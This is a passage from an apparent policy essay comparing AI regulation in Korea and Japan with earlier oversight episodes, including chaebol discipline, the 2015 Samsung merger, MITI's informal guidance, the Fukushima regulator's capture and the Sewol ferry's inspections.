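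Investors and boards were no stricter than the courts. *Too Big to Jail?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2016) studied listed-company managers whom prosecutors accused of embezzlement or breach of duty between 2004 and 2008. At ordinary companies, news of the accusation cut the firm's market value by a quarter on average, and three-quarters of the convicted managers eventually lost their posts. Neither happened at companies in the large business groups. This is a bad sign for the AI Basic Act, which relies largely on developers' concern for their reputation.

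Publicity may curb favoritism in court, though. *Quantifying the Impact of the Revolving Door* found that white-collar offenders were about 15 percentage points more likely to get a suspended sentence if a recently retired senior judge defended them. The advantage disappeared in cases that attracted media attention.

Suspended sentences are also common under the Serious Accidents Punishment Act, Korea's newest safety law for executives. The Act, in force since January 2022, lets courts imprison chief executives whose companies neglect workplace safety and cause serious accidents. By August 2024, courts had ruled on 22 cases and convicted the defendants in all of them, but had sent only three chief executives to prison, according to The Asia Business Daily's *86% of CEOs Violating the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Receive Suspended Sentences*. These figures do not separate chaebol from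 other companies, so they are evidence of general leniency but not of favouritism towards the chaebol.

### The Fair Trade Commission

The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) has the broadest responsibility of any regulator for restraining the chaebol. The government created it under a 1980 competition law. It can investigate companies, order them to change their conduct and fine them. It also enforces limits on shareholdings between companies in the same group.

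In its first years the commission was part of the Economic Planning Board, the powerful ministry that directed industrial policy. Joongi Kim gives this as one reason it achieved so little, because its superiors put industry and trade ahead of competition. The limits on cross-shareholding introduced in 1986 had little effect. In 1990 one or a few firms dominated 135 Korean markets, and almost 80% of these involved a chaebol.

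The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) became a separate agency under the prime minister's office in 1994. The largest groups still kept expanding into new businesses, and the top 30 had 819 subsidiaries by 1997, up from 557 in 1991. Three years is a short time to judge a regulator, but formal independence evidently did not stop the expansion that preceded the crisis. The collapse of half the groups did far more to shrink them than the KFTC's independence did.

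### The Samsung merger

In 2015 the Korean government helped Samsung's controlling family at the expense of its own pension fund. Lee Kun-hee had suffered a heart attack the year before, and press reports predicted an enormous tax bill for his children if they inherited his holdings. In May 2015 two Samsung companies, Cheil Industries and Samsung C&T, announced a merger. Its terms made Lee Kun-hee's son, Lee Jae-yong, the largest shareholder in the combined company, which in effect controls the group, according to *Samsung chief acquitted in final ruling over 2015 merger*.

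Shareholders in C&T would receive 0.35 of a Cheil share for each share they held. The largest objector was Elliott, an American hedge fund with 7.12% of C&T. It campaigned against the deal and asked both the KFTC and the financial regulator to investigate.

The National Pension Service (NPS), which manages the public pension fund under the Ministry of Health and Welfare, held 11.94% of C&T. On 30 June its researchers put the fair ratio at 0.64, so by their estimate C&T's shareholders were getting about 45% too little. The fund also owned 4.61% of Cheil, and that stake would make up for part of its loss.

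In *Republic of Korea v Elliott Associates, LP*, an English judgment from a later dispute, Lord Justice Foxton (2026) reconstructs how the fund came to vote for the merger. Under its guidelines, the fund was supposed to oppose any merger that might damage shareholder value and refer difficult decisions to a committee of outside experts. That committee had just rejected a similar merger at SK. On 29 June President Park Geun-hye, Park Chung-hee's daughter, told her secretaries to "take good care of the NPS voting rights". The next day ministry officials instructed the fund to keep the decision away from the experts and have its internal investment committee approve the merger. They also warned the staff not to say that the minister was involved.

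The fund's researchers then lowered their estimate of the fair ratio to 0.46 by making assumptions that favoured Cheil, but this still left a loss. The head of the research team asked a colleague to find about 2 trillion won of "synergy", meaning extra profit from combining the companies. The researchers raised their assumed sales growth in steps until the total was high enough, and finished in four hours. One of them later said the figure made no sense to anyone. Some employees protested against bypassing the experts, and an outside adviser recommended voting against the merger. The investment committee nevertheless approved it on 10 July by eight votes to four.

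A week later, 69.53% of the votes at C&T's shareholder meeting were in favour. The merger needed two-thirds, so it would have failed without the pension fund's votes.

President Park later told investigators that she had worried about a foreign hedge fund attacking a leading Korean company. Her government gave up some of the value of the pension fund's shares to help a national champion, so the political credit in the previous section's model outweighed the financial stake.

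The NPS had an expert committee, written guidelines and staff willing to object. But the rules did not make clear which committee should decide, so the ministry could pick the one more likely to agree with it. An AI law could have the same weakness if it created an independent panel of safety experts but let a minister choose which cases the panel heard.

### Who paid for the merger?

Courts punished the officials after the government had fallen. The Constitutional Court removed Park from office in March 2017, and that June a court sentenced the former health minister, Moon Hyung-pyo, and the fund's chief investment officer, Hong Wan-seon, to two and a half years in prison each. Park eventually received 20 years for corruption that included taking bribes from Samsung.

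Lee Jae-yong went to prison twice. In August 2017 a court sentenced him to five years for bribing Park and her confidante. An appeal court released him the following February with a suspended sentence. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in 2019, and in January 2021 he returned to prison with a term of two and a half years. The government paroled him after seven months. President Yoon Suk-yeol pardoned him in August 2022, and the justice ministry said the country needed business leaders to help overcome an economic crisis.

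Prosecutors had meanwhile charged Lee with manipulating share prices and accounts to push the merger through. Courts acquitted him in February 2024 and again in February 2025, and the Supreme Court dismissed the prosecutors' last appeal on 17 July 2025. The trial court ruled that prosecutors had not proved the merger was an unlawful scheme to strengthen his control, according to AP's *South Korea's top court upholds acquittal of Samsung's Lee* (2025). The appeal court accepted that succession was one aim of the merger, but found that C&T also had business reasons for it. The acquittals do not undo the convictions of Moon and Hong, because those concerned what officials did to the pension fund.

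Elliott and another American investor, Mason, claimed compensation under the trade agreement between Korea and the United States. A tribunal awarded Elliott $48.5 million in June 2023, of the $770 million it had sought. Mason won its case in April 2024, and a Singapore court rejected Korea's challenge to the award. Mason's tribunal concluded that without the government's interference, the expert committee would have decided the vote and would have opposed the merger.

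Korea had more success against Elliott at first. In February 2026 Foxton set aside part of the award because he did not consider the pension fund an organ of the state, and sent the case back to the three arbitrators. On 30 September they again found Korea liable, this time because the government's own intervention had caused Elliott's loss. The government announced on 28 October that it would not appeal. With interest and costs, it owes about 153 billion won, or $113 million, according to *정부 "'엘리엇 ISDS' 더 안 다퉈"…1530억 배상 확정* (최, 2026).

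The money will come from Korean taxpayers, whose pension fund had already accepted the poor terms. Former C&T shareholders who sued for damages in Korean courts lost, partly because the judges found it hard to say that Hong had changed the committee's vote. Elliott and Mason won because a treaty let them take their claims to arbitrators outside Korea. A Korean hospital harmed by an unsafe AI model would not have that option.

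### Could the state discipline only those it could spare?

Park Chung-hee's record suggests that a government can discipline companies it favours if it controls something they need and can measure what it wants from them. Daewoo's case partly supports this. Its exports were very important to Korea, but it had a debt target that anyone could check, and it could not survive without its creditors. At the time of its 2015 merger, Samsung did not depend on state credit, and officials had no target that the merger would have missed.

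A less flattering explanation is that governments disciplined only the companies they could do without. Shinjin and Kukje were expendable because rivals were ready to take over their businesses. The two sentences Hanbo's founder received are consistent with this, since one court spared him while his group was still useful to the economy. Hyundai in 1992 is a poor fit, because the government squeezed a group it could not have replaced.

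The first explanation accounts for more of the cases, but it needs a large qualification because the government, when it did act, usually replaced the owner and kept the factories running. Amsden noted that the government never let the production facilities of a bankrupt firm go to waste. A safety order would often have to stop a product while leaving the owner in place. Nothing in the history of credit discipline shows that Korean officials would halt a successful product because it was dangerous.

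The frontier AI project gives the government back some of Park's power, because few Korean developers could obtain 10,000 of Nvidia's newest GPUs without the project. The government also has benchmarks, which measure a model's ability about as clearly as export figures measured sales. A safety condition would have to be just as definite, such as a fixed set of hacking tasks that the model must not help an amateur complete. Park's government usually licensed at least two firms in each industry, which made it easier to drop one, whereas MSIT plans to choose a single recipient for its investment.

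## When did companies follow informal guidance in Japan?

Park Chung-hee's officials in Korea could cut off a company's credit, but Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), METI's predecessor, often had no legal power to enforce what it wanted. It relied on administrative guidance (*gyosei shido*), such as asking steelmakers to limit output and oil refiners to hold down prices. If companies usually complied, Japan's voluntary guidelines for AI businesses might achieve more than their lack of penalties suggests, but if they complied only when it suited them, the guidelines will probably have the least effect where they are most needed.

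### How a request works

*Administrative Guidance* (Nakagawa, 1998) explains that a non-binding request counts as guidance only if it falls within the ministry's general duties. Those duties can be very broad. For example, the law that established the health ministry listed "matters relating to water" among its duties, so the ministry's officials could ask for things that no specific statute mentioned.

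Suppose a ministry wants a company to install a safety device that no law requires. An official visits a manager and asks. Even if the official never mentions it, the manager thinks about what else the company needs from the ministry, such as a licence, an import quota or a quick permit. The two then bargain, and the company might agree to install a cheaper device, or the same one a year later. If neither writes this down, nobody else can easily find out what the ministry wanted or what it gave up.

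A company might comply even if it would win in court. Suppose, with invented figures, that the device costs 50 million yen and a stalled permit costs the company 10 million yen a month. If a lawsuit would take a year, refusing costs 120 million yen, so the company does better to comply unless it expects to recover most of that money afterwards.

Officials in every rich country prefer informal requests because they save time. A company that may have broken a rule can fix the problem when an inspector asks, without a formal order. But Miwa and Ramseyer (2002), in *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?*, point out that MITI usually had no formal order to fall back on. It could get its way only if the company agreed or if it could threaten to use some unrelated power.

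### Sumitomo Metals and its coal

The best-known use of such a threat came in 1965. Demand for steel had fallen, so Japan's six largest steelmakers agreed to cut production. In July their presidents set each company's quota at 90% of what it had made between October 1964 and March 1965. They asked MITI to endorse the agreement because it was a cartel, which exposed them to prosecution, and none of them could enforce it.

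Sumitomo Metals was unhappy with its quota. It had invested heavily in new equipment and exported more than its rivals, and it wanted the limits to cover only domestic sales. In November it announced it would stop cooperating. On 19 November Shigeru Sahashi, MITI's vice-minister, said the ministry would restrict the company's imports of coking coal, which it needed to make steel. Sumitomo threatened to sue.

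Most accounts in English say that MITI won. In *Law and Social Change in Postwar Japan* (1987), the legal scholar Frank Upham described Sumitomo's president visiting the heads of the other steelmakers to promise his future cooperation. But Miwa and Ramseyer read Japanese newspapers from the time and concluded that Sumitomo had won.

The coal threat was weaker than it sounded. Sumitomo had about two months' supply in reserve and wanted to make 10% more steel than its quota allowed. If MITI gave it only enough coal for the quota, the reserve would cover the extra production for about 20 months. To exhaust the reserve in six months, MITI would have had to cut the company's coal by a third. Sumitomo said it would then import pig iron, which needed no permission.

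MITI never went that far, and by mid-January 1966 it had accepted Sumitomo's main demand. In the last three months of 1965 the company had exceeded its quota by 88,000 tons, 55,000 of which it had exported. The industry deducted only the other 33,000 tons from Sumitomo's next quota. In August the company announced that it would not comply if the limits continued into October, and MITI ended them that month.

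Miwa and Ramseyer slightly overstate their case when they say that MITI did not punish Sumitomo at all. MITI gave Sumitomo enough coal for its quota but apparently not enough for the output it had planned, and Sumitomo returned to the cartel for several months. Still, the settlement was much closer to what Sumitomo had wanted than to what MITI had first demanded.

Many companies that seemed to obey MITI were following rules that their own industry had requested. In the steel dispute, MITI was enforcing a plan that the steelmakers had drawn up themselves, against the one member that wanted to sell more. *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI* describes how Japan widely legalised or tolerated cartels after the Allied occupation ended in 1952, partly through administrative guidance.

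### Honda, Idemitsu and Lions Oil

In the early 1960s, MITI thought Japan had too many carmakers for the industry to survive foreign competition. It proposed to sort them into three groups by the type of car they made, and to keep out newcomers. Honda, then a motorcycle company, started selling cars in 1963 anyway.

MITI needed a law to stop a company like Honda. It prepared a bill, the Special Measures Law for the Promotion of Designated Industries, but the bill failed. Johnson recounts in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982) that the MITI official Naohiro Amaya later decided the bill's fatal flaw was that it made explicit what people had long accepted as implicit. Companies could accept requests that left them room to bargain, but an order would have ended the bargaining.

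The oil refiner Idemitsu also refused to follow a cartel's limits in the mid-1960s. The refiners' trade association, the Petroleum Federation, asked MITI to make Idemitsu comply. MITI pleaded and negotiated with the company but never threatened it, and had abandoned the limits by September 1966.

MITI had less trouble stopping Taiji Sato, who owned a chain of petrol stations called Lions Oil. In December 1984 he told the ministry that he was importing 3,000 kilolitres of petrol from Singapore to sell at 10% below the going price. The law required him only to notify the ministry. When a MITI official objected that imports would undermine the national policy of protecting domestic refineries, Sato replied that he would leave national policy to others.

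According to Upham's *Privatized Regulation* (1996), the tanker reached Kobe on 28 December. On 4 January, three days before Sato had to pay customs duties on the petrol, his bank manager told him in tears that the bank could not finance a company that defied national policy. The Ministry of Finance had apparently issued guidance saying so. Facing ruin, Sato signed a promise not to import petrol. A company whose president headed the refiners' association bought the cargo, on condition that the paperwork listed it as naphtha, a different oil product.

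Sato found new lenders but could not find another supplier. The Japanese government threatened to delay aid to the Philippines, where he had signed his next contract. Even so, MITI did not trust guidance to stop the next importer. At the end of 1985 the Diet passed a law that required a permit to import petrol and in effect reserved permits for existing refiners.

Much of this account comes from Sato's memoir, *I Was Butchered by MITI*, so it may be one-sided. MITI officials have said privately that he only wanted the refiners to pay him off. But the new law is good evidence that the ministry thought its informal powers were inadequate.

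Tokyo Steel, which made steel from scrap in small electric furnaces, resisted MITI's guidance for about thirty years. MITI wanted to consolidate the small mills under the large steelmakers, and it arranged finance for companies that cut production. Tokyo Steel's owners ignored the cartels and prospered. Upham concludes that informal enforcement can be brutally effective for a while, but lasts only where companies earn more by cooperating than by defying it, usually because a cartel keeps prices high.

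This is discouraging for safety. A limit on output raises prices, so companies have a reason to welcome it and police each other. But a safety measure usually costs each company money, and a competitor that skips it gains an advantage.

### Did a ministry's request excuse price-fixing?

When Arab producers cut their oil supplies in 1973, Japan's refiners jointly raised prices and limited production, with the close involvement of MITI, the industry ministry. The Fair Trade Commission, Japan's competition regulator, challenged the arrangement, and prosecutors charged the companies. The companies argued in their defence that they had followed MITI's directions.

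In 1980 the Tokyo High Court convicted the refiners of fixing prices. It reasoned that MITI's advice was not binding and that the refiners had taken the initiative themselves. The Supreme Court upheld most of the convictions in 1984 but acquitted two companies and one executive.

In Nakagawa's reading of the case, the Supreme Court accepted that guidance could excuse an otherwise illegal agreement if officials gave it properly, in an emergency, when no statutory method was adequate. The refiners lost because they had gone beyond MITI's directions and agreed on exact prices among themselves. Nakagawa knew of no later case in which this excuse had succeeded. Miwa and Ramseyer read the case less carefully, taking it to mean that following MITI's instructions was a crime. They mention only in a footnote that the High Court acquitted the Petroleum Federation in a related case.

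The ruling could matter for AI if a ministry asked several developers to agree to delay their most dangerous models. The developers might worry that the agreement was an illegal cartel. The emergency exception might protect them, but a careful lawyer would want a written law permitting the agreement.

### Limits on official pressure

Even before the oil rulings, courts had begun to limit what officials could do to a company that refused to follow guidance. In the late 1960s MITI stopped a Japanese group from shipping industrial equipment to trade fairs in Beijing and Shanghai. Some of the equipment was on a list of products that the United States and its allies had informally agreed not to sell to communist countries. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court ruled that MITI had acted illegally, because the trade law allowed the ministry to refuse an export only for direct economic reasons.

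Most of the later cases concerned city governments. In the 1970s the Tokyo suburb of Musashino asked housing developers for money for schools and parks, and refused to supply water to a developer that would not pay. Prosecutors charged the mayor in 1978. A court convicted him in 1984, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1989. In 1993 the Supreme Court ruled that developers had to be free to refuse to contribute.

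The Supreme Court was more tolerant in a 1985 case, in which Tokyo's government had delayed a permit while a developer negotiated with its neighbours. According to Nakagawa, the court ruled that officials could wait as long as a settlement remained possible and the applicant had not made a "clear and sincere" statement that it would no longer cooperate. After such a statement, a delay was normally illegal, though the court allowed exceptions if a refusal to cooperate would offend society's sense of justice.

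The developers' court victories came slowly. One developer, Yamaki, won a ruling against Musashino in 1975 and another, for damages, in 1992. A company with a half-financed building might reasonably have paid the contribution rather than wait for a ruling.

In 1993 the Diet wrote some of these limits into a general law, the *Administrative Procedure Act* (English text from Japanese Law Translation). Under the Act, guidance must rely on the recipient's voluntary cooperation, and officials must not treat a company worse because it refused. They must not keep pressing an applicant who has clearly declined, or hint at powers that they cannot or do not intend to use. They must explain what they want, why, and who is responsible. A company that receives an oral request can ask for it in writing, and officials must normally agree. If officials plan to give the same guidance to several companies,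 they must normally publish guidelines first.

The act has large gaps. It does not cover guidance by local governments, although many of the abuses that reached the courts were local. It also does not cover requests made expressly to collect information that officials need for their work. If a ministry asked an AI developer for its test results, the act's ban on penalising a refusal would therefore not apply, though the courts might still protect the company.

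It is hard to tell how much the act changed, because nobody counts unwritten requests. Five years later, Nakagawa still expected local officials to keep making informal demands of companies that wanted to build waste sites, despite a new law on siting them. Upham thought that wealthier companies and closer foreign scrutiny had probably reduced the number of industries where such methods worked, but he doubted that the methods would disappear. More recently, some companies have declined to cooperate with the government's inquiries under the AI Promotion Act. Such a refusal would have been bold for a refiner in 1965, though Idemitsu's experience suggests that it might have been safe even then.

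### How powerful was MITI?

Johnson made the strongest case that MITI could steer companies. He wrote that the ministry had many tools, including import restrictions, cheap loans, tax breaks and control over licences for foreign technology. He also thought that the banking system gave the government an unusually strong hold over large firms. Before the war, Japanese companies had raised about 66% of their capital from their owners, but by 1972 this had fallen to around 16%. They borrowed most of the rest from banks that depended on the Bank of Japan. Companies sometimes revolted, but he did not consider this routine.

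Miwa and Ramseyer reply that MITI hardly had an industrial policy to enforce. They find that banks lent at market rates, so officials had no rationed credit to hand out. The state-owned Japan Development Bank did make cheap loans, but over a third of its lending in the 1960s went to ocean shipping. Sanko Steamship refused those loans because of the controls that came with them, and became the fastest-growing company in the industry. Its market value rose from 3.6 billion yen in 1964 to 514 billion in 1973. MITI was also losing control over imports. The share of imports free of restrictions, by volume, rose from 44% in 1960 to 92% in 1963.

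The law professor John Haley took a position between these two. *Authority with Power*, a review of his book *Authority without Power* (1991), summarises his argument that the Japanese state is involved in almost everything but can compel very little, so it has to persuade and bargain. This fits the Sumitomo settlement well. Okazaki, of the University of Tokyo, thinks MITI's policies did help Japan become rich, because other actors constrained the ministry when it tried to intervene too much.

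Companies had no reason to revolt against guidance they had written, so the rarity of revolts does not settle the argument. The companies that defied MITI are more informative. Sumitomo had coal in reserve and customers abroad, and Sanko could raise private money. Sato, who depended on a single bank for credit, gave in within days. MITI's power seems to have varied a great deal with how easily a company could replace what the government might take away.

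Miwa and Ramseyer are therefore persuasive about large firms in the 1960s but less so about small ones. They also argue that Japanese voters cannot have wanted an interventionist ministry, because they kept electing a pro-business party. This is weaker evidence than their newspaper research, since people vote for a party for many reasons and may know little about what officials ask of steelmakers.

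### Pollution control agreements

The best argument for informal guidance comes from local government. Nakagawa writes that national laws usually prevented cities and prefectures from setting stricter rules on matters such as pollution. If a prefecture worried that a planned waste site might leak into drinking water, it could only ask the operator to build better barriers than the law required or to pay into a clean-up fund.

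From the 1960s, many local governments put such requests into written agreements with polluting companies. In 1964 Yokohama persuaded the Electric Power Development Company to limit the smoke and sulphur from a planned coal-fired power station. The city had no legal power to regulate power stations, but it had some leverage because this one was to be built on land the city had reclaimed from the sea. Other local governments copied the idea, and eventually tens of thousands of agreements were signed. Many set limits on particular pollutants and let local officials inspect the plant.

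Supporters give the agreements some of the credit for the fall in sulphur dioxide in Japanese cities, where average levels more than halved in the decade after 1967. It is hard to say how much the agreements contributed, because over the same period the national government passed stricter air pollution laws and began to charge factories for their sulphur emissions, and industry switched to cleaner fuels.

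A company that refused to sign an agreement could also expect protests, a hostile city government and possibly a lawsuit. Residents were organising against new plants, and voters in several large cities had elected mayors and governors who promised to fight pollution. In 1972 a court held six companies in Yokkaichi jointly liable for illnesses caused by their smoke. Because of these pressures, an agreement could change what a factory did even without proof that it was enforceable.

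Those residents could see the smoke and knew who was ill. They could hardly have put the same pressure on an AI developer whose model might help someone break into a hospital's network, because they would not see the danger until an attack happened. Informal pressure on AI developers therefore depends much more on someone testing the models and publishing the results.

### What outsiders could not check

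Guidance on AI is likely to work best on developers that depend on METI's computing subsidies, but METI may be reluctant to press them because it is paying for them to succeed. Even if it were willing, the 1993 act would probably bar it from withdrawing a subsidy because a developer ignored a safety request, unless the subsidy had required the safety measure from the start.

Unwritten guidance also makes it very hard to find out whether a ministry has done its job. Upham notes that when officials leave decisions to an industry, it is hard to challenge either their choice or the companies' behaviour directly in court. In one of his examples, MITI helped a cement cartel keep out imports in the 1980s, partly by manipulating the testing requirements for foreign cement. A builder who read those requirements would have had trouble telling whether they were meant to keep buildings safe or to protect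 the cartel from competition.

The 1993 act does little for people in the builder's position. Only the company that receives a request can demand it in writing, and the company may prefer to have no record. A later amendment lets anyone who believes that a company is breaking the law ask officials to correct the violation, and officials must investigate as necessary. But somebody has to know about the violation first, and releasing a dangerous model may not violate any law.

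If METI privately asked a developer to delay a model and then accepted one extra safeguard instead, a hospital deciding whether to trust the model would need to see the request, the developer's answer and the ministry's reason for accepting the safeguard. Under current law, the ministry and the developer could keep all three private.

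## What happened when safety was left to the industry's promoters?

MITI, which became METI in 2001, also bargained privately with the companies that ran Japan's nuclear plants. It was responsible for both expanding the industry and keeping it safe. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant and a tsunami flooded its emergency generators. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. In 2014, the Korean ferry Sewol capsized and 304 people died. An inspector who worked for an association of shipping companies had cleared it to sail with about twice its permitted cargo.

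### A safety agency inside METI

From 2001 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's nuclear plants. It belonged to the part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) that promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between regulation and promotion. A separate advisory body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, wrote safety guidelines and reviewed NISA's work, but could not give orders to power companies.

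NISA inspected each plant every 13 months and checked its safety measures every quarter, but it never made surprise inspections, according to The Washington Times (2011). A month after the accident, NISA's spokesman, Hidehiko Nishiyama, conceded that the agency had expected a single group to both promote the industry and keep it safe. In June 2011 the government admitted that NISA had lacked independence, according to Claims Journal's *Japan Admits It Was Unprepared for Nuclear Disaster* (2011).

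### Thirty minutes without electricity

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and most of the pumps that cool it need electricity. If a plant loses both its outside supply and its backup generators (a station blackout), the fuel can melt within hours. Japan's guidelines required plants to survive only a short blackout, in practice 30 minutes, on the assumption that someone would repair the power lines or the generators before a longer one became dangerous.

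Other countries required more. Miyasaka (2021) recounts in *Why was Introduction of Station Blackout Regulation Late?* that American regulators adopted a blackout rule in 1988. By 1989 every French nuclear plant had filtered vents, which relieve the pressure in a damaged reactor while trapping much of the radioactive material.

In 1991 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission set up a working group on whether nuclear plants should prepare for long blackouts. Five experts took part, along with employees of Kansai Electric and Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi. In October 1992 the commission's secretariat asked power companies to "write a composition" on why they need not prepare for blackouts longer than 30 minutes, according to The Japan Times' *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (2012). TEPCO replied that its emergency power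 was reliable and that plants would be safe enough if companies ran them properly. The group put TEPCO's text into its report and left the guideline unchanged.

The 1993 report also described the American and French rules and recommended that each plant estimate its own risk from a blackout. Miyasaka writes that everyone then forgot these comments. The public learned of the secretariat's request in June 2012, and the commission's chairman, Haruki Madarame, apologised for letting companies help write the guideline.

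By then, Japan's parliament, the Diet, had appointed its own commission on the accident. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) includes what seems to be the same request but names NISA as the sender, although NISA did not exist in 1992. If the newspaper is right, the request came from an office in the Science and Technology Agency. In that case, a regulator outside MITI, the industry ministry, let TEPCO draft its own exemption, though the agency was hardly neutral because it funded nuclear research.

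In May 1992, the Nuclear Safety Commission strongly recommended that companies prepare for severe accidents, which can melt a reactor's fuel, but left the measures to them. MITI at first wanted these preparations to cover fires and earthquakes, according to the government Investigation Committee's *Observations and Proposals Regarding Problems Identified through Investigations and Inquiries to Date*. But the programmes that companies completed in 2002 covered only mechanical failure and human error. Japan's voluntary AI guidelines similarly let developers decide which dangers to prepare for.

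### What officials knew about tsunamis

The reactor buildings at Fukushima Daiichi stood 10 metres above the sea, and the 2011 tsunami reached about 14 metres. The Diet's commission, the government's inquiry and Miyasaka together show how much warning TEPCO and NISA had.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | A government research body said a tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima | TEPCO kept its existing estimate |
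| 2006 | NISA and TEPCO shared the knowledge that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all power | NISA gave no specific instructions |
| 2008 | TEPCO calculated possible heights of more than 15 metres, and of more than 9 metres from a study of a tsunami in the year 869 | TEPCO called the figures unproven and built no defences |
| June 2009 | An expert asked at a NISA meeting why TEPCO's safety report ignored the tsunami of 869 | NISA said the final report would cover it, and accepted the interim one |
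| 7 March 2011 | TEPCO told NISA that a tsunami could exceed 10 metres | The tsunami came four days later |

TEPCO never delivered the final report, which was due in June 2009. It quietly moved its own deadline to January 2016. NISA knew that TEPCO was falling behind and did not make it hurry.

This is what one would expect if closeness helps officials learn about a danger but not act on it. But closeness did not get them the most important tsunami estimate in time. According to a newspaper report that Miyasaka cites, TEPCO told NISA staff orally in September 2009 that a tsunami might exceed 6 metres, more than a year after it had calculated a height above 15 metres. NISA also kept no records of its instructions to reconsider tsunami defences and published nothing about them, so outsiders could not ask why the defences had not changed.

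### Capture, ignorance or a promise of safety?

Brookings' *Preventing nuclear meltdown* distinguishes three kinds of regulatory failure, which can occur together: too few resources, poor management and expertise, and capture. The National Diet of Japan's commission concluded that NISA had been captured. The commission interviewed 1,167 people, broadcast almost all its meetings online, and used its legal powers to get documents that NISA had failed to hand over despite several requests.

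According to the commission, the power companies knew much more about their plants than the regulators did, so the regulators let them apply safety rules voluntarily. The companies opposed new rules because the rules might force reactors to shut down or help opponents in court, and they negotiated through their lobby group, the Federation of Electric Power Companies. NISA's place inside METI made matters worse.

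Carpenter and Moss require evidence that the industry knowingly distorted the regulator's decisions, so ignorance alone would not be enough. The 1992 letter does not fit this standard well, because the regulator asked the companies for their excuse. The federation's conduct in 2010 fits better, because it lobbied hard to slow down binding rules on severe accidents after the regulators had begun to favour them. But the earthquake came soon afterwards, so this lobbying can explain only the last part of an 18-year delay.

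The government's inquiry put more weight on other causes. NISA had been too busy with immediate problems to train its staff, and the Nuclear Safety Commission relied on part-time advisers for specialised questions. Experts on reactors and experts on earthquakes sat on separate panels that seldom met. After TEPCO's falsified inspection records came to light in 2002, NISA officials concentrated on restoring trust in inspections and stopped doing their own reviews of the companies' risk estimates.

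Weak expertise explains Japan's weak oversight in the early years better than in the later ones. In 1992 Japan had no established method for estimating the risk of a nuclear accident from an earthquake, but a professional society published a standard for it in 2007. According to the Investigation Committee's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, outside experts advised the Nuclear Safety Commission in 2009 to plan for earthquakes and reconsider its reliance on voluntary measures. The commission's chairman, Atsuyuki Suzuki, postponed the question. He later told the inquiry that no new reactors were due and that his staff were busy with earthquake reviews.

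NISA's director general, Nobuaki Terasaka, gave a more revealing reason. Officials had told people living near the plants that nuclear power was safe, so they found it extremely hard to explain why the plants now needed protection against severe accidents. The government had also argued in court that the existing rules were adequate, and a stricter rule would have suggested that they were not.

Officials who think this way are defending a promise they made on the industry's behalf, and they need not be captured or ignorant to do so. A separate regulator can also be reluctant to admit past mistakes, but it has less to retract if it never had to persuade a town to accept a reactor. MSIT and METI might face the same difficulty if they spent years presenting a national AI model as the trustworthy alternative to foreign ones and then found a serious fault in it.

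In his preface, the Diet commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, gave a broader explanation, calling the disaster "Made in Japan" and blaming obedience, groupism and a reluctance to question authority. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected in the Financial Times that blaming culture lets individuals escape responsibility. A shared culture also doesn't explain why other Japanese companies had prepared better under the same regulator. Kurokawa later described the failure as one of governance.

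### Would an order have prevented the meltdowns?

In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled three to one that the state did not owe damages to people who had fled the Fukushima nuclear disaster. The majority reasoned that, if METI had ordered TEPCO to prepare for the tsunami it calculated in 2008, the company would probably have built a sea wall designed for that estimate. Because the real tsunami was much larger and came from a different direction, the majority concluded that it would have flooded the plant anyway. Justice Mamoru Miura dissented, arguing that TEPCO could also have made its buildings watertight. The majority did not find that officials were right to withhold the order.

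TEPCO has likewise maintained that the tsunami far exceeded anything predicted. There is some support for this, since seismologists had generally not expected a magnitude 9 earthquake along the Japan Trench. The government's disaster council, which had no role in promoting nuclear power, also left the kind of earthquake described in the 2002 warning out of its plans. It wanted firmer evidence before imposing legal duties on local governments.

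A stricter blackout rule might not have been enough either. TEPCO's procedures already assumed that the plant could last eight hours without its main power supply. But the flood also knocked out battery power in some units, and the fuel in Reactor 1 began to suffer damage about three hours after the tsunami. According to the Diet's commission, measures that the United States ordered after the attacks of 11 September 2001 might have prevented the accident, but NISA never passed them on to TEPCO.

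Preparation worked at two other plants. Tohoku Electric had built its Onagawa plant almost 15 metres above the sea, and it shut down safely although it was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi. Ibaraki Prefecture did not regulate the Tokai Daini plant, but its officials noticed that the prefecture's own flood map, which the company did not control, showed higher water than the plant's design assumed. The improvements that followed kept the plant's cooling pumps running in 2011.

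Fukushima Prefecture had also made a tsunami estimate, but according to TEPCO it was no higher than the company's own. Information from outside a company can improve safety only if the outsider happens to examine the right danger.

### How the Sewol got permission to sail

The Sewol's owner, Chonghaejin Marine, bought the 18-year-old ferry from Japan in 2012 and added passenger cabins on its upper decks, which made it less stable. Korea's maritime ministry had delegated the checks that should have dealt with this problem.

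The Korean Register, a private classification society (a body that inspects ships and sets technical standards), examined the altered ferry on the government's behalf. It approved the changes on condition that the ferry carry less than half as much cargo as before and much more ballast, which is water held in tanks low in the hull to steady the ship. The Korea Shipping Association, which represented coastal shipping companies, employed the inspectors who checked ferries before each departure, and the Coast Guard supervised them.

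The Register had identified the danger and set a cargo limit of 987 tons. But the Associated Press reported in May 2014 that the Register had sent the limit only to the owner, and that neither the association nor the Coast Guard appeared to know about it. The ferry had exceeded the limit on 246 voyages in 13 months, nearly all of its voyages with reported cargo.

On 15 April 2014 the ferry's crew reported 657 tons of cargo. Prosecutors later put the true figure at more than 2,100 tons. The crew had offset this weight by carrying less than half the ballast the ship needed. This kept the load line, the hull mark that shows when a ship is too heavy, above the water, so the ferry looked fit to sail to anyone on the quay. The inspector signed the safety form before the crew had filled in the amount of cargo, and a court later sent him to prison.

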